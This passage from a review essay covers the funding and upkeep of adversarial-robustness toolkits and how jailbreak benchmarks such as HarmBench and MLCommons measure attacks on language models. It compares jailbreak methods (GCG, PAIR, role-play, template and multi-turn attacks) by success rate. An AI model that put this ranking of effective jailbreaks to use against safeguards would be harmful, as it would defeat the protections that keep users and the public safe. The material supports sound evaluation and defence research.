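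In mid-2020, IBM gave ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's organisation for open-source AI projects. The Linux Foundation dates the move to July, while Owotogbe and colleagues give June. LF AI (2020) announced in September that it would help IBM's toolkits grow and provide "neutral open governance", meaning that no single company would control them. ART entered as an "incubation" project and graduated in February 2022. LF AI & Data, as LF AI was then called, cited ART's wide adoption, its documented rules for making decisions, and steady contributions from several organisations.

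Graduation certifies how a project is run but does not fund anyone to fix its attack code. After the donation, IBM Research still described its own team as leading the toolbox's development.

### What DARPA paid for

DARPA, the US military's research agency, became the other important backer. In February 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme whose main purpose was to understand why models are vulnerable and to develop defences against broad classes of attack (DARPA, 2019). Intel, which led one of the research teams with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

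Researchers can't judge defences without good attacks, so GARD also paid for evaluation software. DARPA (2021) presented four results:

- Armory, a testbed built by the contractor Two Six Technologies.
- An expanded version of ART.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors.
- A set of "test dummies" from Google, which are defences already known to be broken.

The dummies were meant to teach people how to evaluate a defence, but they could also help check attack code. If an attack fails on a defence that others have broken, the code or its settings may be wrong.

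By DARPA's own account, ART began outside its GARD programme, which aimed to "mature" the library and make it a definitive standard, with new datasets and evaluation methods. IBM was one of the organisations working on GARD, and VentureBeat's *When is ART useful* describes several years of ART's development as part of the programme. The public money therefore went to a library that already had users and a company's support.

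Armory is a clearer case because its developers acknowledge a DARPA contract for the work itself. A researcher wrote a configuration file that named a model, dataset, attack and defence. Armory then started a container with the necessary software, ran the evaluation and saved the results. According to the *armory-testbed* entry on Ecosyste.ms, all of Armory's attacks and defences followed ART's format, which made them interchangeable. It also meant that a faulty attack in ART could give faulty results in Armory.

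GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it for that year and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). That sum was for the whole programme, so it does not show how much it cost to maintain ART. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which helps the armed forces adopt AI.

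### Armory after the programme

Two Six Technologies had planned for the end of GARD. In its *Armory open-source strategy*, written for its next customer, the company said it would support the original Armory until the programme ended and expected to make few further releases. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on 19 January 2024, with 73 issues still open. According to a notice in the repository, everyone outside GARD should use a successor, armory-library.

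The customer was JATIC, the CDAO's project to assemble compatible tools for testing AI, which CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) outlines. Developers copied the original Armory in 2023 and changed it so heavily that they renamed the package. The acknowledgement in Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* repository lists an Army contract for JATIC next to the DARPA one. The new contract kept development going, but a researcher with an evaluation written for the old Armory had to rewrite it or stay on software that nobody was fixing.

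According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* entry, three people made 73 commits to the successor in about a year. It had 18 stars and 61 downloads in a month, while the abandoned original had 227 downloads in a month at a slightly earlier count. Most of armory-library's potential users may be inside the Pentagon, and the star and download counts would not include them. The successor also requires exactly version 1.15.1 of ART. This keeps results consistent, but users miss every correction that ART's developers have made since.

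### ART after the programme

ART also kept a military sponsor. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists ART and Armory among the office's testing tools. The presentation *DATAWorks* describes IBM's work with JATIC on HEART, a "hardened" extension of ART for military uses such as drones and surveillance. Some of the money that followed GARD therefore went into software built on ART, which may or may not have helped maintain ART itself.

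Development has slowed since. In the year to mid-2025, bots opened 101 of ART's 135 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), according to Ecosyste.ms. Such bots usually propose newer versions of the packages that a project depends on. These updates are useful, but they don't detect errors such as an attack returning the wrong image.

pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page gives 7 July 2025 as the date of the latest release, version 1.20.1. On 9 June 2026, OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page put the last update 180 days earlier, in December. There is also a security problem. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a flaw with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 in all versions up to 1.20.1. One component loads model files in a way that can run code hidden inside them, which is a serious fault in a tool for testing other people's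 models.

Observers disagree about how active the project is. Beam's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* profile labeled it "dying" when its last commit was six months old. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists it as "active", with three maintainers able to approve changes and a median response time of 30 days, although slow development lowers its health score.

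The slowdown came after GARD ended, as one would expect if the funding mattered. But by then many researchers had also moved from image classifiers to language models, and IBM had taken on HEART. Which change caused the slowdown can't reliably be determined from one library, especially when the changes came so close together.

### Twenty-eight tools and how long they stayed active

Owotogbe and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how long such tools last. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison and searched GitHub with 43 terms to find more. They kept 17 of the 334 candidates this search produced. They excluded code that only reproduces a single paper, so the study covers software intended for other people to use.

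A tool counted as active if someone had committed to its main branch in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five of the 28 tools were active: ART, SecML Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one, PromptBench, had archived its repository, making it read-only.

To estimate how long a tool stays active, one cannot just average the lifetimes of those that stopped. That would leave out the tools still going, which are often the most durable. Owotogbe and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each active tool for as long as anyone has observed it:

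$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

S(t) is the estimated chance that a tool is still active at age t. Each t_i is an age at which at least one tool became inactive, d_i is the number of tools that became inactive at that age, and n_i is the number still active and under observation just before it.

In an invented example of five tools, three become inactive at the ages of one, three and four years, and the other two are still active at two and six years old. At one year, one of the five stops, so the estimated share still active is 80%. By three years, the two-year-old tool has left the calculation because we don't know whether it will still be active at that age. One of the remaining three stops, and the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. At four years, one of the remaining two stops, and the estimate falls to 27%. The median is the age at which the estimate first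 reaches 50% or less, which here is four years. If we had ignored the two active tools, the median would have been three years.

The real tools, excluding the archived one, stayed active for a median of 3.39 years. Their estimated chance of still being active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. Owotogbe and colleagues counted a tool as inactive only after 180 days without a commit, so the median includes about half a year of inactivity.

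Their paper also contains a second set of estimates, with a median of 2.89 years, 86% still active after one year and 26% after five. They do not explain the difference. The two medians are almost exactly 180 days apart, so the second set may come from an earlier calculation that measured lifetimes only up to the last commit. The 3.39-year median fits the method they describe and appears in their introduction and conclusion.

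Both medians are imprecise because each is based on only 27 tools. The search also favoured popular projects, because it kept only the ten most-starred repositories for each search term. Obscure tools probably don't last as long, so the typical lifetime is probably shorter than the study suggests.

### What the maintenance consisted of

Owotogbe and colleagues also searched the tools' issues and pull requests for nine maintenance-related terms. "API", the interface through which one program calls another, appeared in 320 of them. "Deprecation", a warning that a function will be removed, appeared in 104, and "refactor", meaning to reorganise code without changing what it does, in 77. The team checked a sample of 120 matches by hand and found that 118 were about maintenance.

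Much of this work comes from changes other people make. If a new version of PyTorch renames a function that 30 attacks call, someone has to edit and test all 30, preferably without breaking them for users of the older version. Half of the closed items that mentioned an API were resolved in less than five days, but the average was 54 days because a few stayed open much longer. Problems with backward compatibility (keeping existing users' code working) took a median of 33 days to resolve, though there were only 15 of them.

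These counts can't show how maintainers divide their time. All nine terms were about interfaces, updates and compatibility, so a report that an attack gives wrong results would match only by accident. The most common term, "changelog", appeared in 528 pull requests. Some of those were probably opened by bots, which often paste in the list of changes for the package they propose to update.

An active project can still be slow to respond. ART took 173 days on average to close an issue, compared with 80 for CleverHans. But ART's maintainers had closed 903 issues, and a library with so many users gets harder questions.

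### Company tools and university tools

Owotogbe and colleagues report that tools with industry backing more often showed recent activity, but warn that their groups are too small to establish a cause. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper gives conflicting counts. In the text, they attribute 78.57% of the tools to academia and 17.85% to industry, which would be 22 and five tools, but their table lists 20 academic tools, seven from industry and one by an individual.

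In the table, two of the seven industry tools (29%) and three of the 20 academic tools (15%) were active. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if the five active tools had been spread at random among these 27, industry would have had two or more of them about 39% of the time.

The gap also depends on the 180-day limit. Six of the inactive tools had a commit in 2025, but too early in the year to meet the limit. If any commit in 2025 were enough, three of the seven industry tools (43%) and eight of the 20 academic ones (40%) would count as active, leaving almost no gap.

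The industry tools had very different histories:

| Tool | Company | First and last commit | Commits | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | IBM | 2017–2025 | 13,057 | Active |
| URET | IBM | 2022–2024 | 22 | Inactive |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | 2021–2025 | 64 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | Microsoft | 2023–2024 | 259 | Archived |
| AdverTorch | Borealis AI | 2018–2022 | 309 | Inactive |
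| AdvBox | Baidu | 2018–2022 | 378 | Inactive |
| LLMart | Intel | 2024–2025 | 22 | Active |

IBM maintained ART but not URET, and Microsoft stopped maintaining both of its tools, Counterfit and PromptBench. Counterfit had 82 attacks, more than any other tool in the study, and PromptBench gained 1,386 stars in its first year. AdverTorch, from the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, also lapsed. These companies had enough money to maintain their tools for decades, but a company can reassign the few people who understand the code, which leaves the tool in the same position as one whose author has graduated.

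The original Armory shows that work can stop when a contract ends, and the end of grants is a common and plausible explanation for abandoned university software. But the two SecML tools have persisted, and they come from a university group in Cagliari, the kind of group that normally depends on research grants. SecML Malware, which attacks malware detectors, has been going since 2019 and has six contributors and 242 stars. SecML-Torch, a more general library, dates from 2023. People from the same circle, including Luca Demetrio, wrote the paper on warning signs in failed attacks, so they have been doing research that needs working attack code. That need may explain their persistence better than the source of their money.

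Age also matters, since three of the five active tools started in 2023 or later and had less time to become inactive. Of the 14 tools that began in 2020 or earlier, only ART, from a company, and SecML Malware, from a university, were still active.

The labels "academic" and "industry" don't reliably show who paid for a tool. People at OpenAI and Google wrote much of CleverHans, which counts as academic, and DARPA paid for part of the development of ART, which counts as industry. A proper test of how backing affects maintenance would need records of who was paid to maintain each tool, for how many hours, and when the payments stopped, which Owotogbe and colleagues did not collect. Their yearly pull-request counts for ART are too unreliable to show the effect of GARD. They show no merged requests in any year, while RepositoryStats' *Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page showed 1,148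 by December 2024.

From these cases, I think paid time makes long maintenance possible, whether a company or a university funds it, and that maintenance lasts while the people with that time still need the tool.

### Inactive tools that still work

A tool with no recent commits may be finished, as AutoAttack more or less was. CleverHans still had 1,707 downloads a month in 2025, and 134 other repositories depended on it. Many of those downloads may be automatic, but some people clearly still run it. Foolbox was inactive under the 180-day rule, even though someone pushed code to its repository in December 2025, presumably to a branch other than main.

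Recent commits don't guarantee correct results either. ART's PGD had the last-step error in 2022, after the library had graduated and while IBM was working on GARD. Foolbox's attacks, by contrast, were among the better ones in AttackBench.

When a library is inactive, its users will have to deal with the next incompatible release of PyTorch themselves. Anyone using CleverHans today should first run it on a model whose robust accuracy is already known, in an environment close to the one its maintainers tested. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues asked researchers to report the library's version and the attack's settings. Owotogbe and colleagues would add the exact commit, the versions of the surrounding software, and whether anyone was maintaining the tool at the time of the test.

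## HarmBench and the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark: standard attacks for language models

Unlike AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, jailbreak success rates from different papers usually do not measure the same thing, even when the papers name the same attack and model. Since 2024, several groups have tried to create a common test for language models, but none is yet as well established as RobustBench is for image classifiers.

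Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made the first broad attempt. They define the attack success rate for one harmful behaviour y as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack g generates N prompts, x₁ to x_N. The model f answers each one, stopping after T tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge c outputs 1 if the answer carries out the target behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers have to choose g, N, f, T and c, and Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work.

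### Requests, attempts and settings

Researchers start from a list of harmful requests. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common lists typically hold only 100 to 500. Many papers use only part of a list, in one case 40 requests, often without explaining how the requests were chosen. Researchers mainly justify using so few by the amount of computation required. GCG, a widely used attack that adds optimised text to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings.

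Testing an attack on a small sample of requests gives an imprecise estimate of its success rate. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Using a subset also shifts work to later teams, who have to rerun every older attack on their own subset to make a fair comparison.

The lists also use different definitions of harm. About a fifth of HarmBench's requests are for copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so a design choice can look like a lack of robustness. They would rather test one kind of harm at a time than combine copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score.

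The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Some attacks prepare one prompt and try it once, while others try many prompts and count a success if any answer is harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack with 100 tries will score at least one false success on 63% of requests (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% for a single try. Beyer and colleagues ask authors to keep these two kinds of result separate and to check apparent successes by hand.

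Most papers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but chatbots normally choose at random among the likely tokens, so a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still comply some of the time in ordinary use. The cut-off T also affects results. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T alone could move the success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched the answer for stock refusal phrases, as early judges did.

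Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the same 100 requests against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varying a few details of the software around the model. In the table, the chat template is the formatting that marks who is speaking, the system message is a standing instruction to the model, and the filter removes attack text that no user could enter.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template and a strict filter | 77% |
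| Hugging Face's chat template instead | 85% |
| The filter from a common GCG implementation instead | 78% |
| A filter that allows non-ASCII characters instead | 73% |
| Model weights rounded to 8-bit integers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, many of these differences could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message could not. The loss from 8-bit rounding is six points when both set-ups use the same chat template. The paper's text gives 14 points because it compares two set-ups with different templates.

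A second experiment found a larger effect from a single token. Llama 2 begins each answer with a blank token that does not appear in the printed text. GCG succeeded on 63% of requests when the attack code left this token out of the target answer, and on 91% when the code included it.

Models change too. Rando and colleagues note that companies often patch them once somebody reports an attack. Results can be hard to reproduce even on models that nobody can patch remotely. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the published success rates of some of the attacks they were adopting. They suspect that definitions of success differed, that newer models resist old attacks, and that attacks tuned to one family of models work poorly on others. They don't report how many attacks fell short, or by how much.

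### One hundred answers and two judges

Two teams that agree on everything else can still disagree about what the model did. In a hypothetical example, an attack produces 100 answers. Judge A counts any answer that doesn't open with a refusal as a success, while Judge B counts only answers that contain usable harmful content.

| What the answer does | Answers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
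| Refuses throughout | 40 | Failure | Failure |
| Opens with a refusal, then gives harmful help | 10 | Failure | Success |
| Agrees to help, but offers nothing useful | 25 | Success | Failure |
| Wanders off to a harmless subject | 5 | Success | Failure |
| Gives harmful help | 20 | Success | Success |

The success rate is 50% under Judge A and 30% under Judge B, but the judges disagree on 40 of the 100 answers, so the 20-point gap understates their disagreement. If a developer adds a defence that turns the 20 openly harmful answers into vague ones, Judge A's figure stays at 50%, as if the defence had no effect, while Judge B's falls to 10%.

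Beyer and colleagues tested for this kind of disagreement by running ten attacks on 25 models and scoring all 5.27 million answers with two popular judges, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, a benchmark with a stricter definition of success. As expected, success rates were lower with the StrongREJECT judge. The discrepancy depended on the attack and the model, reaching 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Researchers therefore can't convert one scale into the other by adding a fixed amount, and changing the judge can change which model looks safest. Beyer and colleagues had no human ratings, so they couldn't determine which judge was more accurate.

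Such ratings existed for one comparison. OpenAI had reported that its o1 model both resisted jailbreaks better and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than competing models. Beyer and colleagues read the figures for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet off OpenAI's chart. According to the automated judge, o1 answered safely on 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude on 247. A difference that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. But when people checked the answers, the rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, which is not a significant difference. The judge had underestimated Claude's rate by 11 percentage points and o1's by less than five. Beyer and colleagues still accept OpenAI's overall conclusion, because it also rests on larger internal tests.

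Judges can also fail when somebody is trying to beat them. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that runs the benchmark's own judge on each answer and blocks whatever the judge would flag. The measured attack success rate would be zero by construction, even though harmful answers that the judge misses would still get through. An attack can also fool both the model and the judge, so that the benchmark records a successful attack as a failure.

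Beyer and colleagues also present the case for rough measurements. Small request lists let poorly funded groups test ideas quickly, and a large effect will show up even in a small sample. Image generation advanced quickly while its researchers used widely criticised metrics. These arguments reasonably support using rough measurements to find promising ideas, but they are much weaker when a company or a regulator wants to know which of two models is harder to jailbreak.

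### HarmBench and what followed it

HarmBench standardises most of the choices in the formula. It has 510 harmful behaviours, whereas most earlier test sets had fewer than 100, and 110 of the HarmBench behaviours come with an image. Researchers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410. Every model uses greedy decoding and stops after 512 tokens.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on answers that open with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many judges in use at the time misclassified these. HarmBench supplies its own judge, a fine-tuned language model that agrees with people about as often as GPT-4 does, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). For copyrighted text, it uses a separate program that looks for matches with the original.

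The team then ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every target, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. They also used the suite to train R2D2, a defence against GCG. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that, like GCG, aim for a fixed opening phrase. As can happen when a defence is trained against a fixed attack, it remains vulnerable to a different kind, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

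Other researchers have reused HarmBench's requests and judge more readily than its attack code. Beyer and colleagues used both the requests and the judge, and they cite several later papers that use the judge. But they found that researchers tend to build new attacks in their own repositories, because the shared frameworks are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Researchers also can't count on anyone maintaining a framework for long, which Beyer and colleagues attribute to academia giving too little credit for such work to justify the effort.

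HarmBench itself seems to have had this problem. *Expanding HarmBench* (racinkc1, 2025), a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, reported that a contact at the Center for AI Safety, where many of the benchmark's authors worked, was not planning a follow-up but was happy for others to extend it. This is second-hand, and the Center does not appear to have announced it publicly. Still, no successor from the original team has taken HarmBench's place, and its judge is built on Llama 2, a 2023 model. Beyer and colleagues warn that such judges can misread answers from newer models and defences whose style they never saw in training.

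JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller and more like RobustBench, with which it shares several authors, including Croce and Andriushchenko. It has 100 harmful requests, plus 100 harmless ones to catch models that refuse too much. Anyone who submits an attack has to release its artifacts. AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page, part of a Stanford collection of benchmark data, provides the models' answers under five attacks and stores each judge's decisions separately. This partly solves the judging problem, because anyone with a better judge can apply it to the old answers without rerunning the attacks. The same page marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the scores no longer separate the systems well.

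### The faults that AdversariaLLM set out to correct

Beyer's group in Munich followed its criticism with *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox with 12 attacks, and a companion package, JudgeZoo, with 13 judges. The toolbox corrects the handling of the blank token and several other faults in earlier tools.

One of them allowed attacks that nobody could carry out. GCG chooses the model's input tokens directly, but a real attacker can only type text. For example, a model may have separate tokens for "foot", "ball" and "football". If a request ends in "foot" and the attack adds "ball", the attack code may test those two tokens in a row. When a user types the same text, the model receives the single token "football", and the attack may stop working. Earlier tools, including HarmBench, checked the added text on its own, so they missed merges with the rest of the prompt. Over 3,000 GCG runs, the new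 filter caught about 2% more impossible sequences than existing filters, and the problem affected 94% of the runs.

The blank-token error made attacks look weaker than they were, while the faulty filter credited them with prompts that don't exist. The two errors won't reliably cancel out, because both depend on the model.

Another fault affected batches of prompts, which researchers often run through a model together to save time. Under greedy decoding, each answer should nearly always match the one the model gives when the prompt runs alone. With the standard software and Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the answers matched over 256 tokens. AdversariaLLM's version raised this to 71%. Some chat templates also insert the current date, so the same script can give the model a different prompt on another day. AdversariaLLM therefore saves every token the model receives.

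AdversariaLLM also records the queries, time and computation that each attack uses, and separates the resources spent finding a prompt from those spent sampling answers to it. Language-model attacks have no perturbation budget to hold constant, so these resources are the main remaining basis for comparing them. The toolbox mostly covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and doesn't yet support defences added around a model. Its developers acknowledge that researchers have made little use of earlier frameworks. They made JudgeZoo a separate package because they think people are more likely to share judges than whole attack suites.

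### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdversariaLLM came from research teams, while the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark has a standing organisation behind it. MLCommons is a non-profit founded in 2020 that grew out of a project to benchmark the speed of machine-learning systems. Its board members come from companies and universities. Volunteers lead its working groups, which anyone can join, and contractors handle most business and infrastructure decisions. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is a partner.

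Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, built the first version on AILuminate, the organisation's existing safety benchmark. They sent each model a plain harmful request, called a seed prompt, and then sent versions of the same request that they had altered with known jailbreak techniques. One judge scored all the answers. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

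$$RG = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the non-violating rate, the share of answers that the judge classifies as safe. Comparing NVR with and without the attack shows how much the attack changed the model's behavior, which the plain success rate does not. Suppose two models both give harmful answers to 30% of attacked prompts, but the first also gives harmful answers to 28% of the plain requests and the second to 5%. Their success rates are the same, but their gaps are 2 and 25 points, because the first model was already unsafe and the attacks barely changed its behavior.

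Version 0.5 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark used 1,200 seed prompts in 12 categories of harm. Across 39 text models, the share of safe answers fell 19.8 points under attack, from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse. In a smaller test of five models that also accept images, the share fell 25.3 points. MLCommons treated this version as a trial. It tested only open-weight models, skipped any that failed to run, and did not name the models or the attacks.

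The trial also showed that the score depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The strongest technique had a large effect overall and the weakest almost none, but the score gave them equal weight. Adding attacks that don't work therefore makes every model look more resilient. Carlini had made the same objection to DEEPSEC's averages. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and say that their grades do not assess risk.

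To average over attacks, the benchmark needs a justification for which ones it includes. Version 0.7, from February 2026, was an attempt to provide one and contained no new test results. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they work instead of by the harm they aim at. The scheme has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 mechanisms. Fixed rules assign each prompt to exactly one mechanism, so that two people should classify it the same way. A first tier of mechanisms counts towards the published results, and two further tiers are for research.

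Such a scheme lets an outsider see which kinds of attack a benchmark leaves out, but it doesn't determine how much weight each kind should have. Weighting them equally would still be a choice, since role-play may be far more common among real attackers than coded text.

### What version 1.0 found

MLCommons had planned version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark for the first quarter of 2026 but did not finish the paper until September or later. The benchmark tested eight open-weight models with 12 attacks and 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The results leave out one attack because the judge couldn't handle it.

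The judge follows a written standard with two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives the user practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that endorses a crime therefore counts as unsafe even if it contains nothing useful, whereas StrongREJECT would give it little weight.

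Overall, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points. That is well under half the gap in version 0.5, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress. The models, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the results are not yet comparable.

The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero to bring the overall mean down to 7.57. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Size may not explain this difference, since eight models is a small sample and the dividing line was 31 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Gemma 4 31B. If that model had been counted as small, the smaller group's average would have fallen below 16 points.

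A negative gap is also hard to interpret. The model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused. It may have failed to understand the altered request, which isn't evidence about its safety training. Or it may have given a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which of these happened. The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model has started refusing harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

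Success rates varied as much across attacks as across models. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Coded text, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes of wording had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the 11.08% rate with no attack.

### How much weight the figures can bear

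Some of the samples are small. Violent crime had the lowest baseline of any category (1.56%) and the largest gap (15.11 points). With 24 seed prompts and eight models, that category had 192 baseline answers, so 1.56% is three answers.

The seed prompts are not a random sample either. MLCommons tried about 12,000 candidates on 12 models, discarded any that drew fewer than two unsafe answers, and ranked the rest by how many models answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 from the top 75 in each category. This favours requests that most models refuse when asked plainly, which is sensible for a jailbreak test because a jailbreak is meant to overcome a refusal. But neither the baseline nor the gap is therefore representative of harmful requests in general.

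The judge is the most serious problem. Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels on 859 answers to attacked prompts. It passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with those error rates would report

$$p\,(1-0.164) + (1-p)\times 0.379$$

Even if every answer were safe, this would come to 37.9%. But the benchmark reports 18.65% under attack, and its most successful category of attack reached only 35.7%, so the judge can't have made errors at those rates during the benchmark. The 859 answers probably included a much larger share of borderline cases. They came from only 15 seed prompts and included none from two of the attacks. The published error rates indicate that the judge is unreliable on hard cases, but nobody can use them to correct the results.

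The human labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest. The nine agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88, but less well on the two scales it is based on, with scores of 0.54 and 0.63.

MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of judging errors by grading each model relative to a reference model. For example, a model with at most half the reference's rate of unsafe answers earns "Very Good", and one with three times the rate or more earns "Poor". This removes errors that affect all models equally, but not a bias against one model's style of answer, like the one Beyer and colleagues found for Claude.

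Maple and colleagues report most of these weaknesses themselves. They also disclose that one tested model, Qwen 2.5 7B, helped generate prompts for one of the attacks, which their rules forbid. They calculate that removing that attack wouldn't change the model's grade. For version 1.1, they plan more human labels, a new judge and wider coverage of attacks.

The design also limits each attack to one message, while a real user can keep talking. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 models. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, but fell by 35 points for another model. A ranking based on single messages could therefore be badly wrong for conversations.

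The panel also leaves out the strongest commercial models, because MLCommons can't control what their owners do with the test prompts and their terms of service may forbid such tests. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four of these models in 2026 and measured how much it cost to break each one instead of how often a fixed set of attacks worked. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt. Measuring the cost of a jailbreak is similar to finding the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier. It comes closer to what a defender wants to know, but is harder to standardise because the cost depends on the attacker's skill.

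### Open release and misuse

Publishing a tested collection of jailbreaks might help someone do harm, whereas publishing a working attack on an image classifier rarely does. The projects have drawn different conclusions from this.

| Project | Harmful requests | Attacks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Public | Public | Public |
| JailbreakBench | Public | Public | Public |
| AdversariaLLM | Uses public lists | Public | Public |
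| MLCommons 1.0 | Taken from a public set | Categories public; names, prompts and code withheld | Scoring rules and error rates public; models and settings withheld |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for secrecy. Released attacks make misuse easier, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch once people have downloaded them. Developers can also train against public prompts and tune their models to score well with a public judge, raising scores without improving robustness. MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual kinds of harm, and says it will publish them once it can include margins of error.

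The second reason seems stronger to me. MLCommons takes all its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find most of them anyway. Its collection would add convenience, because the team tried various settings of each attack and kept the most effective. Contamination is harder to undo. Once the prompts are in a model's training data, nobody can tell whether a good score reflects robustness or memorisation. R2D2 shows how a defence can do well against the attack it trained on and still fail against another.

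But secrecy also removes the main way people have found faulty attack code. Carlini could refute DEEPSEC and Sabre because he could run their code, and Beyer's group found the gap in HarmBench's filter the same way. If MLCommons had left out Llama 2's blank token, or let through prompts that no user could type, outsiders would see only a plausible success rate. A second team following the published method would still have to guess the attacks, their settings and the judge. In the terms used for security artifacts, version 1.0 is documented in detail but not reproducible by the public.

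MLCommons instead keeps the prompts, answers, labels and code private, but will show them to authorised auditors and researchers. One of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. A review by someone outside the membership would be more convincing, because staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm are among the benchmark's authors, and two of the eight models it tested are Google's.

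## Which safety benchmarks researchers adopt, and what that rewards

MLCommons keeps its attack code private, but most academic groups publish theirs, so anyone can check whether it runs. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked this for 31 safety benchmarks and looked at which ones other researchers cited most. Their results help test a common complaint, shared by Beyer's group, that academia gives too little credit for usable tools. Benchmarks with working code are cited more than those with no code, but there is no sign so far that researchers are rewarded for writing the code well or maintaining it.

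### Thirty-one benchmarks on a fresh machine

All 31 benchmarks test language models. Twelve cover jailbreaks, 13 cover hallucination (confident false statements), and six cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. The papers appeared between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024. Chu and colleagues searched two academic databases and believe they found every benchmark that qualified. For comparison, they took 382 other papers on the same topics from four GitHub reading lists, which favour well-known work.

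Of the benchmark papers, 87% had an accessible repository, compared with 44% of the other papers. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, then worked through the benchmark repositories separately on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They followed each set of instructions, ran the example scripts, and gave up after four hours of set-up and debugging. When their results differed, the study kept the better one. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

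| Result | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No code to run | 7 | 23% |

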